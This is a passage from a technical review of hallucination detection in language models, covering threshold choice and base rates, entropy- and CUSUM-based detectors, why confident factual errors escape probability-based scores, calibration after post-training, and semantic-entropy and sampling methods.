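On a smooth ROC curve, expected loss is lowest where the slope equals (1 − π)c_f / (π c_m). Here π is the proportion of answers that contain errors, c_f is the loss from a false alarm, and c_m is the loss from a missed error. When errors are rarer, this slope is steeper and the threshold is higher. The chosen threshold minimizes loss on the labelled sample, but only approximately on new answers from the same source.

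A calibrated test compares an answer with a reference distribution built from good text. Under assumptions about how the scores arise, it can limit the false-alarm rate in advance.

### Base rates

The instability signal typically has an AUROC of 0.65 on arithmetic problems and supplied passages. If scores for right and wrong answers are normally distributed with the same spread, the mean for wrong answers is then 0.54 standard deviations above the mean for right answers. A threshold 0.84 standard deviations above the mean for right answers flags 20% of right answers and about 38% of wrong ones.

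Among 1,000 answers of which 100 are wrong, this threshold flags 38 wrong answers and 180 correct ones, so about 17% of flags are correct. Checking answers at random would find an error 10% of the time, so the flags help somewhat, but the detector misses 62 wrong answers. Raising the threshold increases the share of correct flags only slowly.

| Right answers flagged | True alarms | False alarms | Flags that are correct |
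|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 38 | 180 | 17% |
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 23% |
| 1% | 4 | 9 | 29% |

The share of wrong answers matters more. In the experiments of Villani and colleagues, which mix factual questions with arithmetic and reading comprehension, this share ranged from 4% to 78%, with a median of 27%. For the detector that flags 20% of right answers, 7% of flags would be correct when 4% of answers are wrong, 41% when 27% are wrong, and 87% when 78% are wrong. The share of correct flags on a hard benchmark is therefore a poor guide to the share in an application where the model is usually right.

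The detector may not be worth using, depending on how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. If 10% of answers are wrong and a miss is as bad as a false alarm, the best threshold is 4.3 standard deviations above the mean score of right answers, where the detector flags almost nothing. If a miss is nine times as bad, the best threshold flags 39% of right answers and catches 61% of wrong ones, which makes the total harm from errors about 21% lower than with no detector.

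A detector that scores individual tokens with a 1% false-alarm rate produces an average of five false alarms in a text with 500 correct tokens. If false alarms cluster, fewer texts contain any, but the average is still five per text.

Errors are also rarer when counted by token. In the RAGTruth data, which concerns faithfulness to a source, Itkin found that only about 0.44% of supported tokens are followed by the start of an unsupported span. At a 1% false-positive rate, even a detector that caught every start would raise more than two false alarms for each correct one.

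### The Calibrated Entropy Score

The Calibrated Entropy Score (CES) of Villani and colleagues, described in the first section, is the geometric mean of the positions of an answer's mean and maximum entropy in a reference distribution built from good answers. A score above the threshold rejects the null hypothesis that the answer's entropies are consistent with that distribution.

To get the estimated reference distribution within ε of the true one everywhere, with probability 1 − δ, it is enough to have

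ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

good answers. With both ε and δ at 0.05, this comes to 738. The figure is a worst case that counts each answer as a single observation. If every answer has at least ten tokens, 74 answers are enough.

Villani and colleagues also prove that the false-alarm rate is at most

exp( −2m(μ − μ₀)² / (ln d)² )

where m is the number of tokens in the answer, μ₀ is the mean entropy of tokens in good answers, μ is the higher mean entropy that corresponds to the threshold, and d is the number of candidates per step. This bound falls exponentially with length, but it can be very loose. For a 120-token answer, a μ half a nat above μ₀ and a vocabulary of 100,000, it is 64%. With only the top 20 candidates it drops to 0.1%, because entropy can't exceed 3.0 nats. For a ten-token answer with 20 candidates it is 57%. The actual false-alarm rate may be much lower than the bound, but the guarantee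 is of little use for the short answers that factual questions often get. Villani and colleagues acknowledge that the test loses power below ten tokens.

A threshold of 0.95 doesn't give a 5% false-alarm rate, because the score is not a probability of error. Suppose the token entropies in good answers follow an exponential distribution. Its mean is at the 63rd percentile, and the maximum in a long answer is near the 100th, so the scores of good answers approach √0.63, or about 0.80, as the answers get longer. A threshold of 0.75 would flag nearly all good answers that are long enough, while one of 0.85 would flag almost none of them. In very short answers, the mean and maximum vary much more, so either threshold would flag some good answers and pass others.

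Villani and colleagues suggest setting some answers aside, drawing the ROC curve, and choosing the threshold that catches the most hallucinations within a given false-alarm rate. That threshold is the lowest one that keeps false alarms within the limit, so in practice this is the quantile method applied to CES. Finding the threshold requires only good answers, but estimating the miss rate requires bad ones too.

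### Are token entropies independent?

Both bounds assume that the token entropies of a good answer are independent draws from one distribution. Villani and colleagues checked independence by measuring the correlation between each token's entropy and the next in 18,705 answers. The median correlation was 0.061, which would reduce the effective number of tokens by about 11%. In 15.8% of answers, the correlation was above 0.3 or below -0.3. At a correlation of 0.3, an answer of 100 tokens is equivalent to about 54 independent ones.

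They conclude that dependence is mild for most answers, but only 80.5% of answers fell within limits that should contain about 95% of independent sequences. The limits are also wide for short answers, about ±0.62 for ten tokens, so a short answer can fall within them despite strong dependence.

A more serious problem is that the test only covers correlation between neighbours within an answer. One good answer could have higher entropy throughout than another, for example because its question allows many wordings. The usual correlation formula would not detect this difference because it subtracts each answer's own mean.

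The detection results suggest such differences between good answers. In the median experiment, the mean entropies of hallucinated and good tokens were 0.19 standard deviations apart. If tokens were independent, averaging 50 of them would increase that gap to 1.36 standard deviations and give an AUROC of about 0.83, but the median AUROC of CES was 0.653. Many answers had fewer than 50 tokens, which explains part of the shortfall, but these differences probably contribute too.

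On the two general factual datasets, the AUROC of CES without labels ranged from 0.62 to 0.78 across ten models on TriviaQA and from 0.50 to 0.72 on NQ-Open. Mean entropy had a median AUROC of 0.652 over all eight datasets, so the reference distribution adds almost nothing to the ranking. Villani and colleagues claim that it makes scores comparable across models and tasks without a new threshold. That should be its main benefit, but AUROC can't test it because AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold. They also built a separate reference distribution for each of the 80 combinations of model and dataset, so a new model or task would still require calibration data.

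### Alarms during generation

To raise an alarm before the answer is complete, Itkin uses the cumulative sum (CUSUM), a method from quality control that adds up evidence from successive tokens. Let X_t be the measurements at token t, and let p₀ and p₁ be their probability densities for supported and unsupported tokens. The running total is

C_t = max( 0, C_(t−1) + ln( p₁(X_t) / p₀(X_t) ) )

and the detector raises an alarm when C_t reaches a threshold. Suppose five tokens contribute −0.5, 1.2, 0.9, −0.3 and 1.5. The totals are 0, 1.2, 2.1, 1.8 and 3.3, so a threshold of 3 triggers an alarm at the fifth token, although no single token comes close to 3. The total can't go below zero, which stops a long supported passage from delaying a later alarm.

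A lower threshold gives faster alarms but more false ones. Itkin measures false alarms by γ, the average number of supported tokens before one occurs. For large γ, a result by Gary Lorden from 1971 limits how fast any detector can be:

average delay ≥ ln γ / KL(P₁ ‖ P₀)

Here P₀ and P₁ are the distributions of the measurements before and after the onset. The KL divergence is the average evidence per unsupported token, and the detector must accumulate about ln γ nats before raising an alarm. Itkin estimates the divergence at 3.5 nats. With γ = 100, or a false-alarm rate of 1% per token, the minimum delay is ln 100 / 3.5, or about 1.3 tokens. Another estimate, 2.8 nats, gives 1.6 tokens. The true minimum is probably higher, because neighbouring tokens are correlated and each adds less evidence than the formula assumes.

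Itkin tested several detectors on 2,700 RAGTruth responses, 943 of which contained unsupported text. The detectors used 33 features per token, including log-probabilities, text statistics and the output of a natural language inference model, so the results don't show how well log-probabilities could work alone. The best detectors used a recurrent network to estimate the probability that each token is unsupported. The CUSUM version replaced the log-likelihood ratio in the formula with the log-odds of that probability, minus a constant. The table gives the results for γ = 100.

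| Detector | Onsets caught | Average delay when caught |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on each token | 31% | 30.8 tokens |
| Gradient-boosted classifier on each token | 40% | 17.9 tokens |
| Recurrent network, simple threshold | 30% | 13.4 tokens |
| Recurrent network, CUSUM | 24% | 11.5 tokens |

The recurrent detectors took 11 to 13 tokens to react, but they caught under a third of onsets. Unsupported spans average about 11 tokens, so a typical alarm comes around the end of the span. If each miss counts as a delay equal to the rest of the response, the average delay is 56 to 66 tokens.

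The false-alarm rate is also high for a live monitor. The 1,757 clean responses, at about 120 tokens each, would trigger about 2,100 false alarms, while no detector in the table catches more than 380 onsets.

Itkin attributes 12.9 tokens of the improvement over logistic regression to a better score for each token and 4.5 to accumulating the scores. However, the detectors caught different onsets, so the CUSUM detector may have been faster partly because the onsets it caught were easier to detect.

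When the threshold γ was lowered from 200 to 50, the share of onsets caught by the recurrent CUSUM detector fell from 32% to 19%. This is likely because the analysis covers only one alarm per response, so a false alarm before an onset prevents the detector from catching that onset.

Most of the gap between these delays and Lorden's bound comes from the score, which provides 0.78 nats of usable evidence per token, compared with an estimated 3.5 nats in the features. Multiplying every score by a constant changes the threshold but not the delay, so recalibrating the model's confidence would not help.

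Accumulation would probably help less with entropy alone. Snel and Oh found that most of entropy's signal comes at the first token of an unsupported span, so a running total would gain little from later tokens.

### Why a threshold doesn't carry over

A threshold can fail in a new setting because the scores of right answers change, which changes the false-alarm rate. It can also fail because the share of wrong answers changes, even if the scores don't.

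*HalluScan* (2026) chose thresholds for six detection methods by maximizing F1 in one subject, then tested each threshold on the other subjects. Thresholds from subjects with many hallucinations scored between 0.82 and 0.85 on other subjects of that kind, but only 0.06 on commonsense questions.

Error rates explain most of this result, as *HalluScan* concludes. In its data, 93% of answers to scientific questions were hallucinated, compared with 2.5% of answers to commonsense questions. Flagging every answer would give an F1 of 0.96 on the scientific questions and 0.05 on the commonsense ones. A threshold tuned for F1 where errors are common will flag most answers, which works badly where errors are rare. Setting the threshold at a quantile of the scores of correct answers avoids this problem because the quantile doesn't depend on how many answers are wrong, but it still fails if correct answers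 in the new subject have different scores.

A threshold can even fail on new data from the same source. *SECURE-AI* (2026), which classifies cough sounds, rejects a recording if it is too far from a set of reference examples. The threshold that worked best on the validation data had an F1 of 82.0% there but only 34.3% on the test data. The reference examples came from the validation data, so distances in that data were too small, and the threshold rejected many real coughs in the test set. Villani and colleagues also built their reference distributions from the answers they scored. The effect should be much smaller for CES because its reference is a single curve estimated from many tokens, but choosing a threshold still requires answers that were not used to estimate the curve.

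A suitable threshold can differ between models. *When Should LLMs Reason?* (2026) uses an entropy-based score to decide when a model should reason at length, not to detect errors. Its thresholds were 32 for three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, 39 for a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, and between 10 and 30 for models that write at greater length. According to the paper, these values may not transfer to a new model. It includes a procedure for estimating a threshold from a small number of sampled questions.

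A threshold chosen at one temperature, number of candidates or answer length may not work at another. This follows from the arithmetic, although direct tests of how thresholds transfer seem to be lacking. Temperature divides the logits before the softmax. In the toy example from the first section, with logits of 4, 2 and 1, the entropy is 0.52 nats at a temperature of 1, 0.28 at 0.7 and 0.91 at 2. An alarm set at 0.4 nats would flag the step at a temperature of 1 but not at 0.7. Some software returns the probabilities from before this scaling. The entropy for a given context then stays the same, but a higher temperature still makes the model choose unlikely tokens more often, which changes the contexts that follow.

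An entropy alarm set at 3.2 nats can work with 50 candidates per step but cannot fire with 20, because the maximum entropy is then 3.0 nats. Chen and colleagues found that AUROC was stable between 20 and 100 candidates, but this doesn't show that a threshold would transfer from one candidate count to another, because AUROC stays the same if every score falls by the same amount.

If a detector uses the maximum score, a fixed threshold will flag more correct answers as they get longer. Suppose that 0.5% of correct tokens exceed the threshold, independently of one another. The detector would flag 3% of correct 6-token answers but 62% of correct 194-token answers, the average lengths in the factual and RAGTruth data of Agnimo and colleagues. To keep false alarms at 5%, only 0.85% of correct tokens could exceed the threshold in the short answers, and 0.026% in the long ones. Length has the opposite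 effect on a detector that uses the mean. The mean varies less in longer answers, so a threshold set above the typical mean will flag fewer long correct answers than short ones.

The most reliable approach is to compute a separate quantile threshold for each model, group of settings and subject, with different thresholds for short and long answers. A 1% false-alarm rate requires at least 99 right answers in each group, and for factual questions someone has to check that those answers are right. Even a threshold fitted to labelled answers leaves many errors unflagged. *HACK* (2025) chose the certainty threshold that best separated right from wrong answers on two factual datasets, but 9% to 43% of hallucinations still counted as certain, depending on the model and the measure of certainty.

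## Confident errors that stay below the threshold

Even a well-chosen threshold misses errors that a model makes with the same probabilities as its correct answers. Studies of factual questions have found many confident errors. The causes of these errors include associations in the training text and rewards for guessing.

### Equal probabilities give equal scores

Entropy, JSD and the instability signal are all functions of the next-token distributions, so the score of an answer with T tokens has the form

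S = f(p_1, …, p_T)

If a false answer and a true answer have the same probabilities, they get the same score, and any threshold flags both or neither. In the Australia example, a threshold low enough to flag a confident "Sydney" would also flag an equally confident "Canberra". A trained network such as HALT has the same limitation if its only inputs are probabilities. A function that also used the city names could separate the two answers, but it would have to contain the fact it was checking.

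Real answers rarely have identical probabilities, so in practice the argument applies to groups of answers. Suppose that for a share c of wrong answers, the scores have the same distribution as those of right answers. A threshold that flags a share α of right answers will also flag a share α of this group. Even if the detector catches every other wrong answer, its performance is limited:

share caught ≤ (1 − c) + cα

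AUROC ≤ 1 − c/2

If 30% of wrong answers have shift scores distributed like those of right answers, the AUROC can't exceed 0.85, and a detector that flags 5% of right answers can catch at most 71.5% of wrong ones.

These errors can occur even if the model is calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match how often it is right. If a calibrated model gives each of 1,000 answers a probability of 95%, about 50 are wrong, and the probability doesn't show which ones. Chen and colleagues describe a similar failure in which the distributions stay stable throughout reasoning that ends in a wrong answer.

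### Errors on questions the model can answer

A model may be confidently wrong because it never learned the fact. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, looked instead for confident errors on questions that the model could answer correctly. *HACK*, which shares several authors, extends the method. Both use TriviaQA and Natural Questions without supplied passages, so the errors are factual. The method has three steps:

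1. Ask each question six times, once with greedy decoding and five times with sampling at a temperature of 0.5. The model counts as knowing the answer only if all six responses match the reference answer.
2. Ask the known questions again with a different prompt, and keep the wrong answers.
3. Measure the model's certainty in each wrong answer, and count those above a threshold.

In HACK, three base models with 7 to 9 billion parameters passed the first step on about two-thirds of TriviaQA questions and just under a third of those in Natural Questions.

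Simhi and colleagues used two prompts for the second step. One is a child's request for help with a school project. The other, which contains deliberate misspellings, casts the model as the weaker of two students, who only needs to pass a test. HACK found that plainer prompts produced almost as many errors as this student prompt, which could be taken as permission to answer badly. The base Llama model got 5.2% of known TriviaQA questions wrong with realistic requests for help and 6.2% with the student prompt. Across all models, prompts and datasets, the error rate on known questions was between 3.7% and 13.9%. In one case, an instruction to be truthful changed Llama's answer for the national animal of Greenland from the polar bear to the Arctic fox.

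The knowledge test included three example questions in the prompt, while the later prompts included only one, so having fewer examples may explain some of the errors. HACK checked the test by adding to the model's internal activations a vector that points from wrong answers towards right ones. This corrected 13% to 21% of errors on known TriviaQA questions, but only 5% to 7% of errors on questions the model had failed all six times. The difference supports the distinction between the two groups, although most errors on known questions remained.

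Both studies measure certainty in three ways: the probability of the first answer token, the gap between that probability and the second most likely token's, and semantic entropy. They use equal numbers of right and wrong answers to set the threshold, choosing the value that minimizes the total number of wrong answers counted as certain and right answers counted as uncertain. With the natural proportions, in which right answers are much more common, the threshold was lower and more errors counted as certain, so the balanced samples give the more conservative estimate.

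Simhi and colleagues found that 10% to 40% of the errors on known questions were above the threshold. HACK's 9% to 43%, given in the previous section, is also a share of the errors on known questions, not of all errors or all answers. The base Mistral model got about 9.2% of its known Natural Questions wrong, and 39.6% of those errors were certain according to the first-token probability, so certain errors made up about 3.6% of known questions. On TriviaQA it was about 0.9%. Neither study estimates how often a model is confidently wrong about facts it doesn't know, which matters because the models failed all six times on 60% to 64% of Natural Questions.

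First-token probability can overstate certainty when different answers start with the same token. This may have happened when the Gemma model, told to be truthful, changed a correct answer of "pentahedron" to "pentagon". Semantic entropy avoids this problem, and by that measure the base Mistral model was still certain in 11% of its errors on known TriviaQA questions and 20% on Natural Questions.

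To test whether confident errors are just noise, HACK compared the ones that occurred with different prompts. For the base Mistral model on Natural Questions, these sets of errors overlapped by 40.6%, against 13.6% for random sets of errors of the same size. Confident errors therefore tend to recur on the same questions, but they may not have a separate cause, because some questions may produce high probabilities however they are worded.

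### Associations in the training text

A model that closely fits its training text will give high probability to a misconception the text often repeats. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, cite evidence that models copy errors from their training data, but add that later training reduces common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

Confident errors can also arise when everything in the training text is true. In *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) generated profiles of 20,000 fictional people, with attributes such as birth city and employer. A person's surname determined an attribute with probability ρ, and otherwise the attribute was random. They trained small models on some of the profiles and kept others to test error detectors. Detectors based on perplexity, entropy and internal activations did much worse when ρ was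 high, such as 0.9, than when it was zero.

A simplified calculation shows why entropy fails to flag these errors. Suppose there are 100 possible birth cities and someone asks the model about a person it has never encountered. If the surname doesn't help predict the city (ρ = 0), the best prediction spreads the probability evenly and has an entropy of 4.6 nats. If ρ is 0.9, the best prediction gives the city associated with the surname a probability of 0.901, and the entropy falls to 0.78 nats. That prediction is wrong for about one person in ten, but its probabilities are the same whether it is right or wrong.

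Wang and colleagues then looked for this effect in existing models, using short factual questions from SimpleQA. They measured how often the people, places and other entities in a question appear in the same Wikipedia articles as those in the model's answer. With GPT-OSS (20 billion parameters) and Qwen3 (30 billion), every detector did worse as this overlap increased. In the group with the most overlap, most detectors were barely better than chance. These results are correlational, so other differences between the groups, such as how well known the subjects are, could contribute.

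They also prove, for a simplified model of learning, that a method that generalizes well must pick up such correlations. Errors would be trivial to detect if the method only memorized its examples, but it would then be almost useless on new questions.

### Frequent tokens and weak support for the right answer

A model can also get a fact wrong even when the right answer can be decoded from its intermediate layers. Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, tested eight models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on 500 factual questions and examined the first token of the answer. They counted the right token as decodable if it scored higher in the intermediate layers than answers to other questions of the same type. With the simplest decoder, the right token was decodable in 23% to 42% of failures. With a trained decoder, the range was 27% to 31%, compared with 10% to 15% for a control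 trained on random labels.

Whether the right token wins depends on the margin between its logit and that of its strongest rival:

M = z(right) − z(rival)

Ruscio and Thompson split this margin into a baseline, computed from the model's average final state over all the questions, and a part specific to each question. The baseline favoured the rival in 67% to 82% of failures, and tokens that are more common in ordinary text tended to have higher baseline logits. This suggests that a frequent token can start ahead of the right one. Selection probably explains some of the pattern, because the rival is defined as the alternative token with the highest logit.

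Direct tests suggest that token frequency is only a weak cause of these errors. Removing the component of the final state associated with frequency corrected the first token in 1.7% to 5.4% of failures, compared with 0.5% to 2.1% for a random change of the same size. Lowering the rival token's support to a typical level corrected 2.6% to 7.6%. Raising the right token's support to the level typical of correct answers corrected 83% to 92%. This last edit uses the right answer, so it can't establish what caused the original error, but it suggests that weak support for the right token matters more than excess support for the rival.

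These figures come from a corrected version of the paper. The earlier code normalized the final state twice, and the top token computed from that state matched the model's actual top token 16% to 88% of the time, compared with 96% to 100% after the correction. For a three-billion-parameter Qwen model, raising the right token's support almost never worked in the earlier results but worked in 90.7% of failures in the corrected ones, although the prompts had also changed. Ruscio and Thompson withdrew their claim that models divide into those limited by weak answers and those limited by strong rivals, and they call some of the remaining subgroup results provisional.

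They also found facts that a model got right with one prompt format and wrong with another. Copying an internal state from the successful run into the failed one corrected the first token in 56% to 89% of cases, compared with 0% to 12% when the state came from a different question. Each model had only 18 to 45 such pairs, but the result fits HACK's finding that changing the prompt can make a model get an answer wrong even though it knows it.

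A wrong token can outrank the right one with a probability of 0.3 or 0.99. The study therefore helps explain how the wrong token comes to rank higher, but not why the model sometimes assigns it a very high probability.

### Rewarded guessing

Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual way of grading models encourages guessing. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". So a guess with a probability p of being right has an expected score of p, which is always better than the zero for abstaining. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for admitting uncertainty.

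They propose stating a confidence target t in the instructions and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. The expected score of a guess is then

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

which is positive only if p is greater than t. With a target of 0.9, a wrong answer costs nine points, so a model that is 80% sure would do better to abstain.

Rewarding a model for guessing explains why it answers at all, but not why it gives the answer a high probability. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, it gave three different dates, all wrong. This suggests that the model spread its probability over many dates, in which case entropy could flag the answer.

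Training on such rewards can also make a guess more confident. Suppose a model gives three answers probabilities of 40%, 35% and 25%, and each is right that often. The model is right 34.5% of the time (0.40² + 0.35² + 0.25²) if it samples from these probabilities, and 40% of the time if it always gives the first answer. Training that rewards only correct answers therefore favours moving all the probability to the first answer, even though that answer is wrong 60% of the time. Pretraining doesn't have this effect, because its loss is lowest when the probabilities match the true frequencies.

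*Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) reports that ordinary reinforcement learning harms calibration. Adding a Brier score to the reward, which penalizes the squared difference between the model's stated confidence and the outcome, improved calibration and kept accuracy high. However, this fix applies to the confidence a model expresses in words, so it may not help a detector that uses token probabilities.

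### Calibration after post-training

Post-training turns a pretrained base model into an assistant, usually through example dialogues and reinforcement learning. Kalai and colleagues reproduce OpenAI's 2023 measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which show that the base model was well calibrated and that reinforcement learning made it less so.

In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern in open-ended answers from models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. They sampled several answers to each question, grouped them by meaning, and used the largest group's share of the answers as the model's confidence. On four datasets, base models were reliably calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, but instruction-tuned models and base models that wrote out their reasoning first were not.

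Their explanation starts from the pretraining loss. Suppose a model is right only 60% of the time when its confidence is 70%. Lowering the probability of its top answers in those cases would reduce the loss, so pretraining should already have made that correction. But the model can make this correction only if it can predict, before it starts generating, how likely it is to give each answer. This is harder if the answer depends on reasoning it hasn't yet generated. Post-training with reinforcement learning has a different objective, so it doesn't guarantee the same correction.

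*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reviews other explanations. One is that the reward models used in training tend to prefer confident responses whether or not they are right. Another is that training on human preferences concentrates probability on one answer, leaving less for alternatives that could be correct. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites a finding that instruction-tuned models are significantly more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer from a user. The paper also argues that post-training keeps damaging calibration because developers generally don't measure it.

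The change also appears in older models. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) compares the base and chat versions of Llama 2 on paraphrased questions. Rewording a question did little to improve the base model's calibration, which suggests it was already well calibrated on each wording. The chat model's answers depended more on the wording.

This loss of calibration can be serious for a detector with a fixed threshold. HACK found that about 20% of the base Mistral model's errors on known questions had a certainty of at least 0.5, while about 20% of the instruction-tuned version's had a certainty of at least 0.9. A threshold set between 0.5 and 0.9 for the base model would miss many more of the tuned model's errors.

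Choosing a new threshold for the tuned model removes some of this difference. The table shows what share of each Mistral model's errors on known questions HACK counted as certain.

| Certainty measure | Dataset | Base | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-token probability | TriviaQA | 17.6% | 22.4% |
| First-token probability | Natural Questions | 39.6% | 28.7% |
| Gap to the runner-up | TriviaQA | 18.1% | 21.8% |
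| Gap to the runner-up | Natural Questions | 42.1% | 27.2% |
| Semantic entropy | TriviaQA | 11.2% | 22.8% |
| Semantic entropy | Natural Questions | 20.0% | 31.2% |

The share rose in four comparisons and fell in two. If post-training raised the probabilities of right and wrong answers without changing their order, calibration would worsen but AUROC would stay the same. Poor calibration alone therefore does not show that a detector ranks answers worse.

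*Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) found that when a model reasons in writing before making a decision, the token stating that decision has a probability extremely close to 1. This held even in an experiment that flipped the decision to the opposite label. The paper concludes that the token only extracts the conclusion of the preceding reasoning. If so, a detector that scores the answer token would miss any doubt in the reasoning. The experiment concerns classification decisions, so it is indirect evidence about factual recall.

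### Ranking answers without certifying them

The signal is still useful despite confident errors, because confidence and correctness are correlated in most tests. HACK found that right answers had higher certainty than wrong ones overall, on all three measures of certainty. If reviewers can check only some of a model's answers, they will usually find more errors by starting with the least certain.

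A low score is weak evidence that an answer is true. In the earlier example with an AUROC of 0.65, 62 of the 782 unflagged answers (7.9%) are wrong, compared with 10% of all answers.

A theorem by Kalai and colleagues helps explain why probabilities can look better in tests than in use. In the theorem, a classifier accepts a statement if a pretrained model's probability for it is above a certain threshold, and the classifier is tested on equal numbers of valid statements and random errors. If the model is calibrated at that threshold and possible errors far outnumber valid statements, the model's own error rate is at least about twice the classifier's. For example, if the model generates errors 20% of the time, the classifier is wrong at most about 10% of the time.

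But in practice, a detector has to catch the errors the model generates, which tend to have higher probabilities than random errors. For example, a classifier could reject nearly every false birthday and still accept the one false date the model prefers.

### Confident errors in stronger models

The available evidence suggests that confident errors make up a growing share of mistakes as models improve. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) studied factual errors in Qwen2.5 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters and Llama 3 models with 1 to 70 billion. It called an error self-consistent if all 15 sampled answers had the same meaning as the model's greedy answer. On science questions, the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly with model size, while other errors became much less common.

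Repetition of an error is related to high token probability, though the two are not the same. In the four models that Tan and colleagues tested for detection, token probabilities had an AUROC of only 0.46 to 0.63 for self-consistent errors, compared with 0.65 to 0.86 for other errors.

HACK offers more limited evidence on model size. Certainty in errors on known questions was similar in the 9-billion-parameter and 27-billion-parameter Gemma models, or slightly higher in the larger one. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-5's confidence increased with the overlap between the entities in the question and those in its answer, even when the answer was wrong. They measured GPT-5's confidence only through its own ratings and repeated answers, so their results don't show how its token probabilities behave. None of these studies tests the frontier models of 2026.

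The share of errors made with high confidence can rise without calibration getting worse. Suppose a weaker model gives 50 answers with 50% confidence and 50 with 95% confidence, while a stronger one gives 10 with 50% confidence and 90 with 95% confidence. If both are perfectly calibrated, the expected numbers of errors are as follows.

| | Errors at 50% confidence | Errors at 95% confidence | Confident share of errors |
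|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker model | 25 | 2.5 | 9% |
| Stronger model | 5 | 4.5 | 47% |

The stronger model makes about a third as many errors as the weaker one, but nearly half of them are confident. A threshold that flags only answers with 50% confidence would catch 91% of the weaker model's errors and 53% of the stronger model's.

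## Comparison with sampling, semantic and probe-based methods

When a model gives a false answer a high probability, the next-token distributions from a single run contain little sign of the error. Sampling methods instead generate several answers and check whether they agree, while probes use the model's internal activations. On short factual questions, sampling has mostly done no better than good scores computed from a single run, and it misses errors that the model repeats across samples. Probes can do better on common misconceptions, but they need labelled examples and access to the model's internals.

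### Semantic entropy

Semantic entropy measures how much a model's answers to one question differ in meaning. Farquhar and colleagues proposed it as a hallucination detector in *Nature* in 2024. Ma and colleagues give the calculation, which has five steps:

1. Sample n answers to the question.
2. Put answers with the same meaning in one group. Usually a natural language inference (NLI) model decides, and two answers go together if each entails the other.
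3. Multiply the token probabilities of each answer to get its probability, then rescale so that the n answers add up to 1.
4. Add up the probabilities within each group C_k to get p(C_k).
5. Compute the entropy over the groups:

H_SE = −Σ_k p(C_k) ln p(C_k)

A simpler version, discrete semantic entropy, skips the third step and uses each group's share of the answers. Suppose a model answers "What is the capital of Australia?" ten times, as follows.

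| Answer | Times sampled | Group |
|---|---|---|
| "Canberra" | 4 | Canberra |
| "It's Canberra." | 1 | Canberra |
| "The capital is Canberra." | 1 | Canberra |
| "Sydney" | 2 | Sydney |
| "It's Sydney." | 1 | Sydney |
| "Melbourne" | 1 | Melbourne |

Treating the six wordings as separate answers gives an entropy of 1.61 nats. The three groups have shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so the discrete semantic entropy is

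−(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.90

The other 0.71 nats came from differences in wording. With ten samples, the score can range from 0 if all the answers agree to ln 10 (about 2.30) if no two agree.

A single run shows the alternatives only one token at a time. If the model starts with "The", its first distribution mostly reflects how the answer could be phrased. Sampling extends each alternative into a complete answer, and grouping those answers by meaning then removes differences in wording.

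Semantic entropy gives one score per question, so a user who receives "Canberra" and another who receives "Sydney" would both see a score of 0.90. To score a particular answer, a detector can instead use semantic agreement, the share of samples in the same group as that answer. This is 0.6 for "Canberra" and 0.3 for "Sydney".

### Grouping answers by the fact they state

The calculation depends on grouping the answers correctly. If the NLI model failed to match "It's Canberra." with "Canberra", differences in wording would count as disagreement again. Hoche and colleagues argue that this step is the main weakness of semantic methods, because the tools researchers borrow for it weren't built to judge whether two answers to a question state the same fact.

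They tested the usual tools on sets of 1,000 answer pairs and found a different fault in each:

- **NLI models** gave a mean similarity of only 0.29 to pairs of correct answers when one was much longer than the other, such as a three-word answer and a full sentence that both name Paris.
- **General sentence encoders** gave a mean similarity of 0.91 to pairs in which only the key fact had changed.
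- **The language model's own internal states** gave 0.87 to contradictory pairs with the same ending, such as "Paris is the capital." and "Madrid is the capital."

NLI models therefore tend to split groups that belong together, and the other two tend to merge groups that should stay apart.

Hoche and colleagues instead judge factual equivalence with the same encoder they use to weight token entropies. To train it, they sampled answers from an eight-billion-parameter Llama model and used a larger Qwen model to label each one right or wrong. The training pulled pairs of right answers to a question together and pushed right and wrong answers apart. The encoder reads the question with each answer, and two answers go in the same group if their similarity exceeds 0.5.

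With 20 samples per question, the new grouping raised the mean AUROC of semantic entropy from 0.610 to 0.726 across 18 combinations of models and datasets. The gain was much larger on TriviaQA's factual questions, from 0.577 to 0.840. Other semantic methods also improved, and the new encoder did better in 120 of 126 comparisons. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model labelled each answer by comparing it with a reference.

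In the same experiments, the plain average of token entropies, which needs only a single run, had a mean AUROC of 0.640. Semantic entropy did slightly worse than this with the usual NLI grouping and clearly better only with the new grouping.

Every training pair contains at least one right answer, so the encoder gets no direct training on whether two wrong answers match. Semantic entropy also requires separating wrong answers such as "Sydney" and "Melbourne", which the encoder can learn only indirectly. Hoche and colleagues report that the encoder does group identical wrong answers together. This grouping is correct, so better grouping can't expose an error that the model repeats every time.

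### Checking parts of an answer

A single score is of little use for a long biography, since any two samples will differ somewhere. SelfCheckGPT, which needs only the text of the answers, checks each sentence of one response against the other samples. In one version, an NLI model estimates the probability that each sample contradicts the sentence, and the average is the sentence's score. If seven of ten samples clearly give a different birth year and the other three give the same year as the sentence, the score is about 0.7.

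Kumar (2025), in *Detecting Token-Level Hallucinations Using Variance Signals*, proposes a score for each token position, based on how much the log-probability varies across samples:

Var_t = (1/n) Σ_i (ln p_t^(i) − μ_t)²

Here p_t^(i) is the probability of sample i's token at position t, and μ_t is the mean log-probability at that position. Kumar draws three samples and flags a position if the variance exceeds 0.5. Log-probabilities of −0.1, −0.1 and −2.4 have a variance of 1.18, so the method would flag that position.

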